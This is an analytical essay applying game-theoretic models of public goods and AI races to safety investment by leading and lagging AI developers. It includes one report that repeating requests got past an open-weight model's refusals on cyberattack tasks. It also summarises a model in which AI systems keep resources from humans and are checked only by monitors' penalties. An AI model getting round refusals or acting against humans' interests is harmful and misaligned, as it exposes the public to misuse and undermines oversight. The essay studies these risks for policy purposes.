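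The ratings don't measure spending. They depend partly on what companies disclose, and NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* says that Mistral, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek didn't answer the institute's survey. Mistral objected that the framework didn't suit its approach to developing AI.

More companies are also publishing plans for managing risk. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 that published or updated one in 2025. It also says that most risk management is still voluntary, so a published plan is weaker evidence of a contribution than money or research.

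### When attackers can choose another model

A company can train its model to refuse to help with cyberattacks, and it can monitor users and ban those who misuse the model. But an attacker can try another company's model, so the public is only as safe as the weakest safeguards on any model capable enough to help with the attack.

Safeguards on recent open-weight models were weak. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's tasks, but repeating the request a few times got around the refusals. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, set a record among open-weight models on offensive cyber tasks, and that its safeguards didn't block such work. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it still performed well below the newest frontier models.

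As on the island, a wider gap in wealth reduces protection, because the laggard can afford less.

A wider gap in capability, by contrast, can raise average protection by delaying the point at which the laggard's model is good enough for a particular attack. Until then, only the leader's safeguards matter. Suppose the leader builds safeguards of 45 while it alone has the capability, and protection falls to 15 when the laggard catches up. Average protection over the first year is 25 if the lag is four months and 40 if it is ten months. AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare.

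Helping the laggard improve its protection benefited A in the dyke example, but this is harder with open-weight models. After release, the developer can't monitor every copy or withdraw the model, and users can often undo its training to refuse harmful requests. AISI thinks a combination of measures could reduce the risk, but that nothing available now guarantees safety.

The leader would also have several laggards to help. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai all release capable open-weight models, so if one of them improved its safeguards, attackers could still use the others' models. As with the two equally poor islanders, the leader could raise the minimum only by paying for better safeguards at all of these companies.

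Another option is to protect the targets, for example by fixing weaknesses in software before attackers find them. This is like the inner wall that A could build to keep out water from B's side. In Varian's model of attack and defence, the attacker gives up if protection costs the defender less, relative to what she could lose, than an attack costs the attacker, relative to what he could gain. Otherwise, the defender has to do as much as she can and the attacker keeps trying.

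Cheaper models reduce the attacker's costs. A long simulated attack in AISI's tests cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model didn't get as far. Defenders can use the cheap models too, so the prices alone don't show which side benefits more.

### Is the pace of development a commons?

When one developer trains and releases models faster, everyone has less time to test them and prepare for their effects. That time is a shared resource that developers can overuse, like the fish in a fishery. In the one-season fishery model, a wider wealth gap reduces overuse, because the richer fisher catches less and the poorer one has too few boats to make up the difference.

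This prediction depends on the laggard's lack of capacity, which seems to be a weaker limit in AI. DeepSeek came close to GPT-5's score with about one sixteenth of the computing power. A laggard can copy published methods or train its model on a stronger model's answers (distillation). The leader's work can therefore increase the laggard's capacity, whereas in the fishery the leader's boats only leave fewer fish for the laggard.

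The two-season fishery may fit better if waiting lets developers build safer and more valuable systems later. As the gap between leader and laggard widens, the laggard then stops waiting first, and a moderate gap can be worse than either equality or a very large gap. Paying the laggard to wait can benefit the leader, unless the laggard could earn too much by going ahead or the leader can't check that the laggard is waiting.

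A uniform limit could be hard to agree on. If only the leader had reached a cap on computing power, the cap would slow only the leader, just as a quota of four boats restricted only the fisher with six. Purely voluntary restraint has also been unreliable. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that, according to the index's reviewers, the four top-ranked companies have weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause.

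### When the players are competitors

Unlike A and B in the earlier model, AI developers care how much their rivals keep for private use, because a laggard that spends money on its products can take customers from the leader.

Neutrality still holds with this change. If wealth moves between two contributors and each adjusts their gift by the amount their wealth changed, both have as much left to spend on products as before. Neither gains an advantage over the other, so the old outcome is still an equilibrium.

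But competition makes free riding more harmful to the pair. Suppose each player's payoff is its spending on products times total provision, divided by the square root of its rival's spending on products. If each has 60 to spend, they still provide 40 in total, because neither can change what the other spends. The best total for the pair rises from 60 to 80, because each player's spending on products now lowers the other's payoff.

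Competition matters most when the leader considers helping the laggard. Suppose A has 90 and B has 30 in the weakest-link example. A can do nothing, give B 10, or share a safety method she already has, which halves the cost of B's safeguards.

| A's payoff | No help | Gives B 10 | Shares the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rivalry | 1,125 | 1,200 | 1,800 |
| Divided by the square root of B's private spending | 290 | 268 | 465 |
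| Divided by B's private spending | 75 | 60 | 120 |

Giving B money stops being worthwhile for A because B spends half of it on products. Paying for B's safeguards directly would have the same effect as giving him money. But with these tastes, B always spends half his wealth on safeguards. If their price halves, he builds twice as much protection and spends no more on products than before, so A gains however strong the rivalry is.

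This assumes that the method improves only safety. Under the strongest rivalry in the table, A would lose by sharing the method if it also made B's spending on its product more than 60% more effective. Blomquist and colleagues call this overlap between safety and capability the "safety-capability paradox". For example, interpretability research, which studies how a model works internally, can make a model easier to oversee but also help people build more powerful applications.

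They think some other work is easier to separate from capability, including monitoring tools, testing procedures and incident response plans. A leader worried about competition should be more willing to share these than methods that also improve products.

The fishery models need less adjustment, because each fisher's catch already depends on how many boats the other sends out.

### When outsiders bear the harm

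In Olson's model, the players' stakes add up to one, so a single owner of all the stakes provides the best amount. But much of the harm from unsafe AI would fall on people who don't develop it. Suppose the developers together have a tenth of the total stake, and the group's benefit is 20√*G* as before. Even if they merged into one company, that company would provide 1, while the best amount is 100. A developer with half of their combined stake would provide 0.25.

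Olson's prediction about who contributes still holds, but even complete concentration no longer solves the problem. A government may have a larger stake than the merged company because it also represents people who would be harmed. In this example, a country with a fifth of the total stake would provide 4, four times as much as the merged company. Blomquist and colleagues similarly suggest that powerful states may provide some AI safety for their own benefit, though competition between them could offset part of the gain.

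The fishery result also holds only in part. Suppose every boat that goes out does 6 worth of damage to people on shore. Two fishers who send out four boats each catch a total of 32 but cause damage of 48. A sole owner sends out six boats, so the catch and the damage are both 36. Concentration still helps, but three boats would be best for everyone taken together, and the owner has no reason to stop at three because the damage falls on others.

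Legal liability could bring developers' stakes closer to the full harm a failure would cause. Varian shows that when safety depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, the court should fine whoever can prevent a failure most cheaply, and the fine should equal the others' losses. This rule can fail when safety depends on the weakest link, because everyone must then take care, but a player who is fully compensated for a failure has no reason to. A court can instead set a standard of care and hold liable anyone who falls below it. For AI, courts would need to judge which safeguards are adequate, and they would need power over developers in other countries.

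Blomquist and colleagues warn that calling AI safety a global public good could weaken the responsibility of the leading developers and states. A farmer who doesn't clean a canal fails to provide a benefit, while a developer who releases a dangerous AI model creates a new risk. The public-goods models treat both as contributing too little, so we can't use them to decide who ought to pay.

### When safety work sells products

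Alignment work aims to make AI systems do what people intend. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) points out that this work matters commercially as well as for safety. Customers will pay for a model that is reliable and follows instructions. Alignment work is therefore an impure public good, like the canal work that brings a farmer extra water on her own field.

In that case, laggards also contribute, because they can't get all the benefit from the leader's work. Exact neutrality usually fails, as it did when B enjoyed giving. A wider gap between the leader and a laggard can reduce total provision while both contribute, and raise it only after the laggard stops contributing. The prediction that only the leader contributes is therefore more likely to hold for work that customers don't notice, such as research on how to control systems much more capable than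 today's.

The ratings offer limited support for this distinction. The index's reviewers judged all nine companies' efforts on existential risks "entirely inadequate". We would expect companies to make the least effort where the private reward is smallest, but these risks may also be the hardest to reduce, which could explain the low ratings too.

Guest and colleagues recommend that governments and others acting in the public interest support alignment work that specifically reduces the risk of accidents or misuse. A grant for work that a company would do anyway may just free the company's own money for other uses. Outsiders can also find it hard to tell which work reduces these risks, because companies can describe improvements in capability as safety work, a practice known as *safety-washing*.

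Requiring companies to share their results also has a drawback. If a company can no longer gain an advantage from its safety research, the research becomes closer to a pure public good and the company has less reason to do it. Public ratings have the opposite effect. The Future of Life Institute says its index is meant to create reputational pressure, which gives a company a private reward for being safer than its rivals. This reward is probably weakest for developers whose customers care mainly about price or being able to modify the model.

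## How does the size of a lead affect safety in models of AI races?

Developers in models of AI races contribute to safety by giving up time, instead of the money that contributors give up in the public-goods models. A developer that takes care may lose its position to a rival that doesn't. If a disaster happens, it hurts everyone, including the careful developers.

A wider lead makes the leader safer in some of these models and more reckless in others. The effect depends largely on whether the race ends with a single winner or the developers keep competing.

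### A race with a finish line

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and each chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding disaster, so a level of 0.3 leaves a 70% chance of disaster. The losers' safety levels have no effect, because those teams never finish their AI.

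The teams also differ in how much they mind losing. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which uses the same set-up, calls this *enmity*. It ranges from 0, where a rival's safe victory is as good for a team as winning, to 1, where it is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose A's capability is 0.3 higher than B's, enmity is 1, and both know this. If A chose a safety level of 0.5, B could win with a level just below 0.2. B would then have almost a 20% chance of a safe victory, which B would prefer to losing. So A lowers her safety level to 0.3, where B can't get ahead even with no safety.

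With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, A can choose a safety level of 0.6. B could win only with a safety level below 0.3, and a 30% chance of winning safely is worth no more to him than a 60% chance that A wins safely, which he values half as much. In general, the leader's safety level is her lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With enmity at 1, doubling the lead from 0.3 to 0.6 cuts the risk of disaster from 70% to 40%. A windfall clause, under which the winner promises to share very large profits, would help in the same way as lower enmity.

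Armstrong and colleagues also asked what happens when teams know less. The table is for two teams with an enmity of 1, where each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and a maximum. A higher maximum makes skill matter more compared with skipping safety.

| Maximum capability | Average risk if both capabilities are known | Risk if neither team knows any capability |
|---|---|---|
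| 1 | 67% | 50% |
| 2 | 42% | 0% |
| 4 | 23% | 0% |

A greater spread in capability reduces the risk because the best team is usually further ahead. Adding teams increases the risk because the top two are usually closer together. With five teams and a maximum capability of 1, the average risk when capabilities are known rises to 83%.

*Racing to the Precipice* finds that teams can be less safe when they know where they stand, a result it describes as surprising. A team that doesn't know its position can't tell whether a small cut in safety would change the winner, and the cut would make its own victory more dangerous. If both teams know that the race is close, they also know that a small cut would decide it, so they have more reason to make one. Knowing that the gap is wide can make the leader safer, but this can't fully offset the added danger in close races, because no leader can be more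 than completely safe.

### How do people behave when they fall behind?

When enmity is 1, the laggard in this model takes no precautions, however far behind he is. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that real players also take more risks when behind. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. Unsafe development was faster and paid more immediately, but it added to the player's own risk, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the version. The participants' attitudes to risk didn't fully explain their choices, which also depended on how they had started and what their opponent did.

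Players in the experiment bore only the risks they took themselves, as in the evolutionary model in *To regulate or not* (2019), so safety was not a public good and they couldn't free ride on each other's caution. The experiment is good evidence that falling behind can make people reckless even when they alone would suffer, but it doesn't show how they would behave if their rivals shared the danger.

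### A race without a finish line

Teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose only once, while later models let developers learn or respond during the race. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) cites a 2022 model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe in which waiting gives developers time to learn more about a risky technology. It also cites a 2024 paper by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager on how uncertainty about rivals' capabilities affects investment in safety.

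In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms each choose a speed between zero (a pause) and one (racing), which they can change at any time. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or of institutions, rises at a fixed speed between zero and one. A disaster is possible only while the more capable firm is above this threshold. It can then happen at any moment and would permanently end both firms' profits. Until a disaster happens, each firm's profit grows with its own capability and falls as its rival's capability grows.

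We can simplify one of their examples by keeping the danger constant above the threshold. In this version, safety advances at half the maximum speed. A firm's own racing increases its profit at a rate of 2 per period, and its rival's racing reduces it at a rate of 1. The firms discount future profits at a rate of 3, and the disaster rate above the threshold is 0.9.

Suppose the firms start level, exactly on the threshold. If both race, their profits grow at a rate of 1, and a firm's expected value per unit of current profit is 1/(3 − 1 + 0.9), or about 0.345. If both keep pace with safety, their profits grow at only 0.5, but there is no danger, so the value is 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.4. Both firms therefore prefer to keep pace with safety, which Fudenberg and Koh call *pacing*.

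But if one firm races regardless, the other does best by racing too. If the two are tied, slowing down would cost it profit without reducing the danger, because the racing firm would create that danger anyway. Even if it were ahead, it would lose more by pacing than it gained, since its profit growth would fall by 1 and the disaster rate by only 0.9. So there are two equilibria, as there were with the dyke and the drain.

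| Disaster rate above the threshold | What the firms can sustain from a tie |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | racing |
| 0.5 to 1 | racing or pacing |
| Above 1 | pacing |

If safety advances at speed *v*, and α and β are the effects of a firm's own progress and its rival's progress on profit growth, the two cut-offs are (1 − *v*)(α − β) and (1 − *v*)α. The lower cut-off comes from comparing both firms racing with both pacing. The upper one comes from comparing racing with pacing for a firm that is ahead of a rival that always races. Faster safety progress lowers both cut-offs. If safety advanced at 0.6 instead of 0.5, the upper cut-off would fall to 0.8, so a disaster rate of 0.9 would be enough to rule out perpetual racing.

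People who favour racing often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is best whatever the rival does, just as Kim always did best by not paying for the canal. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes this, arguing that racing makes rivals more likely to race and leaves less time for caution. In Fudenberg and Koh's middle range, the game is indeed not a prisoner's dilemma, since a firm's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do, but both firms can still end up racing.

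### When does the leader wait?

Now suppose the leader is on the threshold and the laggard is some way below it. The leader can keep pace with safety until the laggard catches up, after which both pace, or it can race from the start. With the same numbers, these are the leader's values per unit of its current profit:

| Lead | Leader paces | Leader races |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.345 |
| 0.1 | 0.370 | 0.345 |
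| 0.3 | 0.344 | 0.345 |
| 0.5 | 0.337 | 0.345 |

The leader waits if its lead is below about 0.29 and races if its lead is larger. Waiting benefits the leader because it eventually leads both firms to pace. But the further behind the laggard is, the longer this takes, and the leader's advantage shrinks in the meantime. If the disaster rate is above 1, a leader on the threshold paces whatever the size of its lead, because pacing is then worthwhile even while the rival races.

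The opposite happens in *Racing to the Precipice*, where the leader can spend any lead she doesn't need to win on safety, because it has no other use. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, every extra bit of capability brings more profit, so the leader has no spare lead to spend on safety.

If the leader is already above the threshold, its existing capability remains dangerous during a pause, and safety may take too long to catch up for the pause to be worthwhile. If the danger rises with the distance above the threshold, the leader may race for a while before pausing.

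In this model, the laggard races until it catches up, however wide the gap. Only the leading firm's capability creates danger, so the laggard can profit from progress without adding risk. Its racing also shortens the leader's wait. The assumption that only the leader creates danger is plausible for risks that only the most capable systems pose. It does not fit misuse well, since a laggard with weak safeguards can be dangerous while it is still behind.

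### What if progress is hidden?

Firms usually develop a model internally before they release it. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed delay before a firm's new capability becomes visible to its rival and starts to affect profits and risk. A firm that has agreed to pace can then race in secret for the length of the delay.

In the example, pacing is sustainable only if each firm can detect its rival's cheating within about 0.61 periods. In that time, a cheating firm would build a lead of 0.3, which it would keep even if its rival started racing as soon as it found out. If the disaster rate is above 1, the detection delay doesn't matter, because neither firm wants to race.

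Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from showing their internal progress to an outside evaluator. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, more information about rivals makes disaster more likely. The results differ because Armstrong and colleagues' teams can't respond to each other once they have chosen, so they can use information only to work out how much safety they need to give up. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond, so information lets each of them threaten to race if the other does.

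### Three labs and a prize

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models AI labs racing for a commercial prize that the first to finish is likely, but not certain, to win. The race starts with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its computing power to spend on capability research. A disaster at any lab destroys the future value of all of them.

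A faster lab gets its rewards sooner and is more likely to win the prize. But with three equal labs, each bears only a third of the loss that its own extra speed can cause. A common rule that maximised the labs' joint value would reflect the whole loss but not the prize, since one of the labs will win the prize at any speed.

| | Share of computing power for capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
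|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 75% |
| One lab slows to the best common share | 0.06% for that lab, 35% for its rivals | 57% |
| Best common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 47% |
| Best common rule with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 6% |

The race takes 18 months, or 69 under the common rule with no limit on delay. Gan took the 75% and the 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, assumed that racing labs put half their computing power into research, and chose the strength of the contest to match, so these figures aren't forecasts. If the risk starts at 25%, the common rule reduces it to about 4%. Comparing one lab's restraint with a common rule is more informative than the levels. In the baseline, a lab that slows alone reduces risk only 27% as much as it would if the others had to slow equally.

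The labs in this model are identical, so Gan has no direct result about a wider gap. But his formula for the prize shows how a head start changes a lab's reason to hurry. In the baseline, a head start of a year multiplies a lab's odds against each rival by 2.5. With one leader and two laggards who are level with each other, and with the danger held fixed, arriving one month earlier raises expected value through the contest by:

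| Leader's head start | Leader's chance of the prize | Gain for the leader | Gain for each laggard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 12 months | 55% | 2.1% | 2.3% |
| 24 months | 75% | 1.3% | 1.8% |

A wider gap gives every lab less reason to race, and the leader's reason weakens most because the leader already has a good chance of winning. This result depends on the size of the prize, which in the baseline is three times the value each lab keeps whether or not it wins. If the two were equal, a lead of a few months would slightly strengthen the leader's reason to race.

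### What does publishing change?

Gan also considers the case where every lab publishes its capability findings at once, which he calls open source in its ideal form. No lab could get ahead, so racing would not improve any lab's odds. Each lab's research would also speed up all the others, and the labs would share equally the danger and the benefits of arriving sooner. In the model, the labs slow to the same pace as under the common rule.

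In *Racing to the Precipice*, the race is most dangerous when teams are equal, because even the smallest cut in safety decides the winner. The labs in Gan's model are also equal, but none can get ahead by cutting safety. A narrow gap therefore helps only if the labs can't widen it again. Real labs publish late and keep some research private, so some of the competition would return. Gan's model also leaves out foreign rivals, who could use the published findings. It counts only the danger of losing control over AI, not the risk that published methods might help people misuse it.

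Labs would still race if they published their safety findings. Gan calculates what happens when safety research becomes 25% more productive, though he doesn't model publication separately. If labs kept the same pace, the risk would fall from 75% to 63%. Instead, they increase capability research from 50% to 61% of their computing power, and the risk falls only to 66%. Sharing safety methods would probably have a similar effect. It would still reduce the risk, and a leader could do it without giving up its lead in capability.

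### Can careful developers fall behind?

In the earlier models, each player's wealth is given, but in a long race, what a developer keeps this year may determine how much it has next year. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) studies this process in a population of AI systems that share resources with humans. Some systems care about humans and give up part of their resources, while others keep everything. Each system grows in proportion to what it keeps.

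All the AI systems that care about humans benefit when any of them gives to humans, so Mohseni treats giving as a public good and uses Bergstrom, Blume and Varian's model. A system gives only if every system that cares more has already given all it has. If even one system with resources cares too little, it outgrows the rest. Within a finite time, the humans' share then falls so low that they are no better off than before AI.

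Penalties can prevent this. Suppose caring systems leave 20% of their resources to humans. Systems that keep all of theirs will spread unless they expect to lose at least 20% in penalties. If monitors catch half of these systems and take 30% of their resources, the expected loss is 15%, so they still spread. To prevent this at the same detection rate, monitors must take at least 40% from each system they catch.

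Mohseni's players are AI systems, not companies, but the same reasoning applies to A and B from the first model. Suppose each person's wealth next year is proportional to what they keep this year. If A starts with 70 and B with 50, both keep 40, so A's lead disappears within a year. If A starts with 90 and B with 30, A keeps 45 and B keeps 30, so A's wealth falls from three times B's to one and a half times B's.

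The effect is probably weaker for real companies, because investors can replace money that a developer spends on safety, and some safety work attracts customers. The argument is strongest for safety work that neither investors nor customers reward.

### Proposals to slow down in 2026

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on developers to "pace the frontier", meaning to slow the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI soon supported the idea. More than 1,300 people in the field also signed an open letter urging the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. Critics, including the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz, warned that government intervention could mainly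 protect the established companies.

This support is what we would expect in Fudenberg and Koh's middle range, where both firms prefer pacing but neither wants to pace alone. But companies that hoped regulation would hold back smaller rivals might say the same things. A company gives up little by voicing support in public, so we can't tell from its statements which explanation is right.

On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each agreed to set up internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties, and doesn't limit the speed of development. Gan concludes that it won't slow the race, because each lab would gain as much from moving fast as it did before.

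Audits could still reduce the danger. If they led every lab to raise the share of its computing power spent on safety from 5% to 25%, the risk in Gan's model would fall from 75% to about 54%, even though the labs would also put more into capability research. With the same safety spending and a common rule on speed, the risk would fall to about 4%. Such a rule might raise legal problems, however, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.

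A developer could promise to pause only while it is well ahead, rather than unconditionally. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader gives up little by making this promise, because it can be careful with little risk of losing when its lead is large, but not when its lead is small. In Fudenberg and Koh's middle range, the promise covers the wrong cases, because only leaders with small leads gain from waiting. The promise also lapses when a rival catches up, which is when the danger is greatest in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

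A pause by one developer would be hard to interpret, because the developer might be confident of its lead or might have found a fault in its own system that would have made it stop anyway. To test the theoretical models, researchers would need to know how far apart the developers were before the pause and whether the others then slowed down or sped up. Released AI systems show this only after a delay. Evaluators with access to unreleased systems could measure the gap sooner, but they would have only a few companies to compare, and those companies respond to the same news, customers and governments.
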